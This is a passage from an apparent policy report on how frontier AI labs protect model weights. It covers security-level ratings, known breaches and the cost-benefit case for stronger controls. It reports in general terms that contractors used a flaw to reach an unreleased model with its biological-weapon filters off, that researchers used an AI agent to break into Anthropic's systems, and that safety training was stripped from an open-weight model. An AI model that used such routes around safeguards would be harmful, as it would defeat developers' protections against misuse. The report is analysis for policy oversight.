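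Leaving security to companies also means relying on them to keep promises that are burdensome. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to secure its models against states, no agency or court could have enforced that promise.

Some developers now want the law to require lab security. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that governments require a security programme that covers weights, research secrets and insider threats, and includes regular attempts by testers to break in. Developers would give an agency detailed documents on request and tell it what kinds of weakness the testers found. They would also have to report any theft of weights within 15 days, even if no one was hurt, which would close the gap in SB 53. The rule would apply to companies above a certain size, starting at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

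This proposal counts in Anthropic's favour because Anthropic would accept duties that it couldn't drop later. But the proposal is less demanding than it looks, because it calls for security "scaled to the consequences of compromise" without naming a level, although Anthropic's own policy recommends about SL4 for the industry once models are capable enough. It also lists the failures that should lead to civil penalties, including failing to test models, publish a framework or report incidents, but the list doesn't include weak security. A developer with poor defences could apparently avoid a fine by describing them honestly and reporting any theft on time.

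The case for public money is that a company will buy too little protection if a theft would mostly harm others, as in the Larkfield example. Nevo's proposal for government-owned SL5 data centres follows from this. The objection is that frontier developers can already afford a lot of security, so a federal grant for ordinary controls might replace money they would have spent anyway. A grant is easier to justify for work that no single company would fund, such as research on chips that protect weights from the owner of the building.

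The disagreement is partly about different levels of security. SL3 is a good candidate for a mandate because companies can afford it and a common rule would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping it. A mandate alone would probably fail for SL4 and SL5, because companies can't collect foreign intelligence or grant security clearances. The government would have to provide those, even if companies paid for everything else.

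Congress could also leave developers with weaker duties than they have now. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal system for governing AI and temporarily override some state laws. Anthropic says Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal. If Congress overrode SB 53 without adding a federal security duty, large developers would no longer have to tell Californians, even in general terms, how they protect their weights.

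## Whether the protection holds, by outside ratings and known breaches

If developers and governments have paid for better lab security, the labs should be harder to steal from. Outsiders can check this using independent experts' ratings and what intruders have accessed. Companies have less control over these than over their own announcements, but both are weaker evidence of effort than they first appear.

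### The ratings reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminals but not states. Faisal (2026) gives a fairly full account of the story in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

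Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, gave a similar judgement on the record, saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what it takes to stop a state like China. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen thinks the labs would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow model development. Rosen also wants the government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

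Anthropic disputes the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. It isn't clear what information RAND had instead. In Faisal's account, only Anthropic identifies RAND as the assessor, while the unnamed sources mention RAND only as the author of the scale. Reuters said it couldn't independently verify the report.

Working from outside, RAND might have missed a control that Anthropic keeps secret, such as a very low limit on outgoing data, and rated the company too low, but it might equally have rated it too high by missing a long list of exemptions or a forgotten copy of the weights. Anthropic's objection is therefore a good reason to treat the rating as uncertain, but not to assume that the true level is higher.

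Anthropic's own documents also suggest roughly the same rating, just below SL3. SL3 requires protection against rogue employees with good access to the weights, but ASL-3 excludes them from the threats it covers. To refute the rating, Anthropic would need to show that its controls, such as two-person approval, stop these employees even though it hasn't promised to stop them.

OpenAI has never said which attackers its security should stop, so its rating cannot be checked in a similar way. The case against OpenAI depends much more on Rosen and the two unnamed sources.

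EconoTimes, Faisal and Mehta all retell the same Financial Times article. Their agreement adds almost no evidence, so the ratings should count only once.

Outsiders have criticised the labs' security for years. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs and found that some labs had "pitiful" protection against espionage. The labs may have improved by the time of the 2026 ratings, but comparing the two assessments doesn't show this, because "pitiful" isn't a level on RAND's scale and the two groups of assessors may have looked at different things. A congressional office could ask RAND whether it rated the same companies in earlier years, and by what method.

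### What a rating near SL3 implies about spending

Ladish guesses in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that commercial incentives can get a lab to SL3. If that is right, OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly the security that their customers and shareholders would have wanted anyway, and the ratings are no evidence that additional spending has made the weights much safer.

The labs could still have spent more on security without it affecting their ratings. Anthropic's moonshot research and the work on SL5 won't stop attackers until they produce something a lab can install. The labs may also have had to spend more just to stay at the same level as AI made attacks cheaper.

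A rating also combines many controls, so one serious gap can keep it low. A lab that fixed everything except its protection against insiders would have spent a lot and still be below SL3. The list of failed requirements would therefore be far more useful than the overall level, because it would show whether the missing controls are expensive ones or cheap ones that the lab neglected.

### Secrets taken from OpenAI and Google

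Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its AI technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), the details came from an online forum where employees discussed their work, and the intruder apparently didn't get training data, algorithms or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but didn't disclose the breach publicly. The New York Times, which revealed it in July 2024, reported that executives thought the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

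The account leaves out how the intruder got in, so the control that failed to keep them out can't be identified. OpenAI also had an internal weakness, because employees were discussing technical secrets where one intruder could read them. Restricting each discussion to the employees who needed it would have limited the damage at little expense, but researchers would have lost some of the benefit of talking freely with colleagues. More spending on ordinary login security might have kept out a lone hacker, but that is a guess without knowing how the hacker got in.

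The clearest proven theft from a frontier developer was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into a supercomputer, while secretly working with technology companies in China. The designs are closer to research secrets, and he didn't take model weights.

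According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The uploads began in May 2022, and Google didn't discover them until about a year and a half later. Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work.

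In the Ding case, Google's monitoring of data leaving its laptops failed, and so did its checks on where employees were. Lack of money probably wasn't the reason, because Google has one of the largest security operations of any company. It could have blocked uploads to personal accounts from the laptops of people who worked on its chips, or let each of them see fewer files, but both measures would have annoyed many honest engineers. This suggests that, at least in 2022, Google was more willing to spend money on security than to inconvenience its employees.

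### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026 outsiders got access to Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic used for Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group got in with that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group said it wasn't using the model for hacking.

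Anthropic's August risk report, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), probably describes the same incident, though some details differ. A few contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights or customer data and didn't get into Anthropic's core networks.

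The several weeks of undetected access matter more than the fast, ninety-minute response. Anthropic learned about the access from an outside tip, so its own monitoring had missed people using one of its most dangerous models. If the contractors had found a route to the weights instead, several weeks would have been plenty of time to copy a file of a few terabytes, unless the limits on outgoing data were very strict.

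Anthropic's control over which models each key could reach failed, and the contractors used models outside their assigned work. Vetting was also weak. Anthropic had left it to the vendors and now thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026.

More effort would very plausibly have prevented this breach. It is cheap to restrict a contractor's key to the models the contractor is supposed to test, and to raise an alarm if the key is used to reach an unreleased one. Anthropic could afford both measures, but it doesn't seem to have thought enough about this part of its business. It now says its February 2026 risk report didn't consider these platforms as a source of risk. A bigger security team might have looked there sooner, so spending may have mattered indirectly.

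The contractors never had a copy of the model, and Anthropic could cut off their access, so the incident was closer to account misuse than to theft of weights. It counts against Anthropic's lab security mainly because the model was unreleased and the intruders got in through the company's supply chain.

### Researchers inside Anthropic's office systems

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that researchers at the security firm Cathedral had used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers reached some data in the sales, human resources and IT systems, including meeting notes, pay, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic says they didn't reach the weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also says its monitoring detected some of the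 activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

The result is mixed for Anthropic. Its monitoring did better than it had in April, and the researchers didn't get from the office systems to the weights. But AiSeek doesn't say whether they tried. If they didn't, the test provides hardly any evidence about the defences around the weights.

The data they accessed would also be useful to a spy. Slack messages can contain research secrets, as OpenAI found in 2023 with its own messaging system. A list of salaries and recent job offers would help a foreign intelligence service choose employees to approach.

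It is hard to say whether more money would have kept Cathedral out, because the specific flaw isn't public. The break-in came about six months after Anthropic began its company-wide effort to harden its defences, with about 150 engineers on loan. That effort was expensive and still left a way in. Anthropic may have put the weights first, which would have been sensible, and planned to secure the office systems next.

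### No reported theft of weights

None of these incidents involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. The labs' defences may have stopped every serious attempt, but there may also have been no serious attempts, or a theft that was never detected or made public.

A lack of reported thefts proves little about a firm's security. Suppose an analyst thinks Larkfield, the invented firm, is equally likely to be strong, stopping 90 per cent of serious attempts on its weights, or weak, stopping 30 per cent. A thief makes one serious attempt during the year. If every theft became public, a year without news would raise the chance that Larkfield is strong from 50 to 75 per cent. But if Larkfield notices only half of all thefts and discloses only half of those, a year without news raises the chance to just 54 per cent. If nobody made an attempt, the chance should stay at 50 per cent.

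Labs would probably miss or hide some thefts. Google took a year and a half to discover Ding's uploads. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach out of the news for more than a year, and California's law still wouldn't usually require a developer to report stolen weights. Logging can also fail. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the biological filters and the logs for about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now thinks it is more likely to have similar problems it doesn't know about. The failure shows that a well-funded lab can leave part of its own systems unmonitored for almost a year, though a gap in those logs wouldn't hide someone copying the weights.

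It is less clear how often states make serious attempts. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that the labs are recruiting from US intelligence, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. The labs would be unlikely to do this if they saw no threat. The chief executive of Strider says Big Tech is targeted "in the same way" as countries, but his company sells intelligence about state espionage, so he has a commercial interest in saying so. States also have a new motive to spy on the labs. Faisal notes that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten existing encryption. Spies might therefore now want those research files as much as any model.

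The most useful missing evidence is a record of failed attempts. If a lab could show that it had caught a state-backed team before it reached the model weights, the lack of a known theft would be much stronger evidence that the lab's security works. Representative Khanna asked five developers for this kind of record in the autumn.

### What one breach proves about spending

A breach is also weak evidence that a company spends too little. Suppose a careful company of Larkfield's size has a 60 per cent chance of an embarrassing break-in each year and a careless one has a 90 per cent chance. One break-in would then raise the probability that Larkfield is careless from 50 to 60 per cent. Break-ins in three successive years would raise it to about 77 per cent, if each year's outcome is independent.

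Organisations with enormous security budgets get hacked too. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), US officials suspect hackers tied to China of breaking into several government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. The attackers used an AI tool called Artex, which can automate attacks on many organisations. This suggests that a lab could spend heavily on security and still be breached by the same attackers.

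Companies that look harder for flaws also find more of them. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that people in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026. The break-in exposed a weakness in OpenAI's product, but the programme was designed to find such weaknesses. If analysts treat every such discovery as proof of neglect, companies will have a reason to run fewer tests or keep the results secret.

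The details of a breach usually say more about effort than the fact that it happened. An aide or journalist could ask:

- Had anyone inside the company reported the weakness before, and what happened to the report?
- How long was the intruder inside before anyone noticed, and did the company or an outsider notice first?
- Would a cheap control have stopped the intruder, or only one that would have slowed research?
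- Has the company closed similar gaps elsewhere, or only the one in the news?

By these tests, the unauthorized access to Mythos Preview is the known case that most strongly suggests too little effort. An outsider noticed it first, it lasted for weeks, and cheap controls would probably have stopped it. The Ding case is better evidence that a rich company avoided controls its engineers would dislike.

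## How the record compares with what hawks and safety advocates say

A demand for better lab security means more if the person making it says what they would give up for it, and more still if they follow through once they have the power or money. Most people making such demands in this debate want someone else to make the sacrifices. The main exceptions are a few developers, which have made real sacrifices, but much smaller ones than their own warnings seem to call for.

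### What hawks asked for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known demand for stronger lab security in June 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that American labs would leak key research secrets to China within 12 to 24 months. He wanted data centres, including those that run finished models, to have no outside connection and to be as secure as military bases. Researchers would be closely vetted and monitored and would work in rooms built for secret material, and the NSA or a similar agency would keep testing the defences.

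Aschenbrenner also thought the US would be better off if every lab accepted a 10 per cent slowdown for security, because keeping a lead at 90 per cent of the speed is better than letting rivals steal all of it. Few other hawks are this candid about what they would give up, but the comparison is lopsided because it assumes that the controls work completely and that everything leaks at once without them. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made that its top priority. Full protection might therefore require the government to take over much of the work, and he doesn't estimate how large a sacrifice that would be.

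His 24 months ended in June 2026, and public evidence doesn't settle whether he was right. Chinese developers are still only months behind. Leaked secrets could explain that, but so could distillation, published research and good work of their own.

Other national-security writers have asked for less. In January 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) called for better security for data centres and high-risk models, and in March it called for the government to work with companies on raising security requirements. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, asked mainly for shared intelligence, voluntary guidance and a lead agency. The table compares these demands with the government's known response by early December 2026.

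| Demand | Who made it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated data centres, vetted staff and NSA testing | Aschenbrenner | Standards promised for military and intelligence data centres; no known programme for private labs |
| Higher security requirements for labs | CNAS | Work on standards; no federal minimum |
| Fast sharing of intelligence about spies | The Cipher Brief | A three-year pilot in a Senate committee's bill |
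| Voluntary guidance on protecting unreleased models | The Cipher Brief | Congress ordered NSA guidance on AI theft, with no deadline or sum |
| Security conditions for weights held abroad | The Cipher Brief | The administration withdrew the existing rule |
| One lead agency for AI security | The Cipher Brief | Not established |

The government has responded most readily where the demand was cheap and voluntary.

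Some hawks deny that stronger security involves a tradeoff. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI told The Washington Times in 2024 that it was "an illusion" to think security would let China catch up, because thieves were already taking American work routinely. If he is right, slowing research to improve security would reduce the US lead only a little. But this argument doesn't show that the hawks who make it would still support stronger security if it reduced the lead substantially.

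The newest demands are for binding requirements on labs or action by the president. Feldman and colleagues addressed their eight proposals to the president in November 2026 because they see lab security as a national responsibility. Mehta reports that in December Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". According to Faisal, Neuberger also thinks the labs' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match their talk of risk. Her criticism is fair, but governments, including the one she served in, should also be judged on whether their spending matches what they say about the risk.

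### What hawks did with power

Neuberger served under President Biden, whose administration issued its only rule on securing model weights in its last full week. The rule's conditions covered only copies held abroad. This shows that the government acted late, but it is only modest evidence of how Neuberger ranked the problem, because she may have argued for more in private and the models of 2024 were much weaker.

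The Trump administration has adopted much of the hawks' language, and it had detailed warnings early. A 2025 study found that every AI data centre was vulnerable to Chinese espionage. Its authors told Perrigo that an unredacted version had circulated in the White House (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). That year the administration withdrew Biden's rule, partly because of the burden on companies, and gave lab security one sentence in its AI Action Plan.

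The administration did impose a large burden in June, through its export-control order over the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, puts the worldwide shutdown at 18 days.

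Officials have imposed no comparable measure to prevent the theft of model weights. One reason may be that a company can fix a hole in a model's safeguards within weeks, while protection against theft by states takes years to build, and no government wants to keep its country's best models offline for that long. A requirement with a deadline two or three years away would let the models stay online while companies build that protection.

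Officials might now have a gentler way to press developers for stronger security. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the August framework for reviewing models a "de facto" licensing system. If developers feel unable to release a model without the government's agreement, officials could ask for better protection of the weights in return for that agreement. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote in October, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had done this.

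Lawmakers have mostly used powers that require little sacrifice, such as hearings, letters and orders to agencies. In September the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asked the administration to give all senators a classified briefing on safeguards for powerful models and China's access to US technology, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and security* (2026). The request will be stronger evidence of commitment if the senators who attend then vote for funding or a binding requirement, particularly one that companies in their own states oppose.

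### What safety advocates asked for

AI Lab Watch was harsher than most hawks about the companies' plans, but more patient. It thought SL3 or SL4 would be very inadequate for models that greatly speed up AI research, because if thieves could take such a model immediately, its developer couldn't put safety first without rivals overtaking it. But it didn't think strong security was necessary yet, and wanted companies to prepare to move to SL5, starting with the work that AI won't soon make much faster.

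AI Lab Watch also demanded that each company say what security it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, and admit when it falls short, which would cost almost nothing. Anthropic has since done roughly this. It recommended about SL4 for the industry at certain levels of capability, and admitted in August 2026 that it can't stop attacks by states. But AI Lab Watch had expected companies to name SL5 for models that make their staff ten times faster, which is a higher bar than Anthropic set.

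Safety advocates readily accept slower AI research, but this is weaker evidence that they value security than it would be for a hawk. Many of them want slower progress anyway, so they would see a 10 per cent slowdown as partly a benefit. Whether they accept help from the military and intelligence agencies is a better test, because it could give those agencies more control over AI. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish accepts this trade-off, favouring a partnership between government and industry while recognising that government involvement has risks.

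Other safety advocates reject the hawks' national-defence framing. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to the *Situational Awareness* series, argues that treating AI as a matter of national defence helps to create the dangerous race that Aschenbrenner describes. An advocate can hold this view and still want strong security for model weights. But it makes a joint campaign with hawks harder, since the two groups may agree on the controls and disagree about who should run them.

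### What safety-minded developers did with money

Safety advocates have rarely held public office, but people who share many of their worries run Anthropic. Ladish recalls that Anthropic's security team had two people in 2022, both part-time. By February 2024 it had a few dozen, and Anthropic planned to double that soon. Any company expanding so fast would have added some security staff, but this growth is still evidence that Anthropic does more than talk about security.

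Anthropic's forecasts imply a need for much stronger security than its spending reflects. AI Lab Watch quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as expecting models that are probably smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields by 2027. Such a model would be an obvious target for the most capable states. Yet by May 2026 Anthropic doubted that it could isolate its networks within one to two years, and it had dropped its promise to achieve security against states on its own. Faisal notes that Anthropic says it is investing heavily to close the gap. Either Anthropic is investing too little to protect the models it forecasts, or nobody could have met that deadline by the time Anthropic tried.

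According to policy text that AI Lab Watch quotes, Anthropic had also said that if it lowered its safeguards because a rival had weaker ones, it would "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. It changed the policy in 2026 for a similar reason, and it has proposed a law that includes a security duty. An analyst could check the size of the effort in Anthropic's federal lobbying reports. These list total spending and the issues lobbied on, but not the amount spent on each issue, so the analyst would also need to ask which bills its lobbyists pushed and whether lab security was among their priorities.

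Developers' joint appeals have mostly concerned the security of other organisations' computers. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter about AI-enabled hacking. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the letter asks organisations to make cyber defence "an immediate leadership priority" and fix weaknesses in their own software. The request applies to the signatories too, but as reported it sets no standard for guarding model weights, so labs gave up almost nothing by signing.

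### Why the gap exists

Several overlapping explanations could account for the gap between words and spending, but they predict different behaviour. The developers' record best fits a combination of two, that most of the harm from a theft would fall on others and that delay hurts developers more than the expense does. The government's behaviour looks more like waiting for someone else to pay.

Some of the developers' actions count against the view that their talk about security was empty. Anthropic moved engineers and paused new features, and OpenAI delayed training runs, although both also had commercial reasons. Constantin reported that the labs also recruited from US intelligence. However, Anthropic dropped its promise about states before it had to keep it. Empty talk is a better explanation for politicians' letters and industry statements, which required little of the people who made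 them.

In a more cynical version, the warnings serve a commercial purpose. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that big US labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. If the labs' only motive were commercial, they would demand action against Chinese rivals and resist duties on themselves. They have complained to the authorities about distillation, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for laws that would cover their own security. Neither has specified a demanding level of security, so a cynic can reply that the duty they want would cost them little and might burden smaller competitors more.

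Aschenbrenner and Ladish both describe lab security as a tragedy of the commons, in which each company does what suits it and all of them end up worse off. Under this theory, labs would buy only roughly as much security as their business needs and say they would do more if their rivals had to. That is close to what happened. The ratings put the two leading labs at or just below SL3, and the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all make some protections depend on what others do. The theory fits the government less well, because a government is supposed to care about harm to people outside the labs and so make up the shortfall in security.

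Putting speed first could explain how both companies and governments have behaved. A company with that priority will spend money on security but refuse controls that slow research, and a government that shares it will avoid burdening the company. Hawks try to have both speed and security. CNAS's 2025 proposals, for example, combine better security with less red tape and faster construction of data centres. Anthropic kept adding to its defences but gave up its promise to pause. The known delays for security lasted only weeks. The June shutdown is again the exception, since officials accepted a sudden stop that the company hadn't chosen.

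Shortages of skills and hardware are real, but they explain why nobody has SL5 much better than they explain the gaps below SL3. The Cipher Brief mentions a lack of cybersecurity workers and says some experts think today's commercial products can't protect an internet-connected system against a state. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter. The US spent more than $50 billion on its intellectual property alone and had every reason to protect it, but China got many of the designs by first breaking into less secure suppliers. If shortages were the main problem, though, labs would have finished everything that was already feasible, and a contractor's key would not have given access to an unreleased model for weeks.

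The evidence that each side is waiting for the other comes mostly from whom they ask to act. Feldman and colleagues ask the president, Neuberger wants the government to compel the labs, and the labs ask for legislation. Congress has ordered guidance that labs can ignore. But a lab that mainly wanted to avoid delay would behave in much the same way. It would help to tell the two apart if Congress offered to pay half the extra cost of building an SL4 data centre. If labs applied, they had probably been waiting for the money, and if none did, delay was probably the real obstacle. There is no public record of such an offer.

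People may also think the threat is smaller than their public statements suggest. Some have said so openly about the models of the time. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 wouldn't do much for China, and AI Lab Watch also thought strong security would be needed later. Both stressed that preparation takes years, so by their reasoning a lab could leave strict controls switched off in 2024 but should already have been preparing them.

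This explanation is weaker for the developers by late 2026, because Anthropic has warned investors about theft by states and the labs have hired intelligence staff. The government's private view is unknown. If analysts judge the threat to be modest in classified assessments, officials have a decent reason to spend little, but that makes it harder to justify repeating the warnings.

### Is strong security worth its price?

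There is also a credible argument that hawks and safety advocates both ask for too much. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and nobody can withdraw a model after publication. A spy who steals a closed model may therefore gain only what anyone could download months later. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, forced a year's worth of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle.

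Distillation further weakens the case for securing model weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) notes that distillers want to understand a model's reasoning as well as capture its answers. Developers can close suspicious accounts, but rivals can also buy conversations from third parties, which is much harder to stop, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). A sceptic can fairly ask why a lab should slow its research to protect its weights if competitors can learn so much from the model's answers.

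The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, took a bleaker view and assumed that China was already downloading all of the labs' research and code every night. Nothing public confirms this assumption. If it were true, modest improvements would achieve very little, and only a drastic change would be worth paying for.

If security controls slow a lab by 10 per cent, Aschenbrenner's figure, the lab loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose a theft would wipe out a 12-month lead. Counting only lead time, the controls are worthwhile if they cut the annual chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points. If the lead is only four months, they have to cut it by more than 30 points. Few labs could show that any set of controls does that, so the sceptical case holds on these assumptions.

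The best reply is that a competitor can't distil an unreleased model without access to its answers, or download an equivalent until someone publishes one. The Cipher Brief made unreleased models its main concern in 2025 for this reason. It also pointed out that a thief with a large model's weights can distil it in private into smaller, cheaper models, which helps to get around US limits on advanced chips.

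A thief gains a longer lead by stealing a model before its release. Suppose a lab uses a model internally for six months before selling it, and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after that. A thief who steals the model on the first day has it ten months before the equivalent appears. Security controls would then have to cut the annual chance of theft by only 12 percentage points to justify a 10 per cent slowdown.

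A lead of a few months may also become more valuable. AI Lab Watch estimates that models that made a company's staff ten times faster would roughly triple the overall pace of AI progress, because computing power would limit the gain. A four-month lead would then equal a year of progress at the earlier pace. Aschenbrenner's worst case is a theft at this point, when a rival could use the stolen model to automate its own research and the original developer would lose the time it had to be cautious.

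Safety advocates also have a reply that doesn't depend on who is ahead. Ladish argues that a group willing to steal a model is unlikely to be careful with it. His team removed the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model, for a few hundred dollars. The argument matters most when the stolen model can do something dangerous that no open-weight model can.

The argument for SL4 or SL5 security is therefore weak for a model with a close open-weight rival, and much stronger for an internal model that can automate research or has an unusually dangerous ability. A lab might reasonably guard the two differently if it starts building the stronger protection years before it needs it. A congressional office could ask each developer how long its best unreleased model has been in internal use and how long the company expects open-weight developers to take to match it. A company that says its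 lead is short has a reason to keep its security budget modest.
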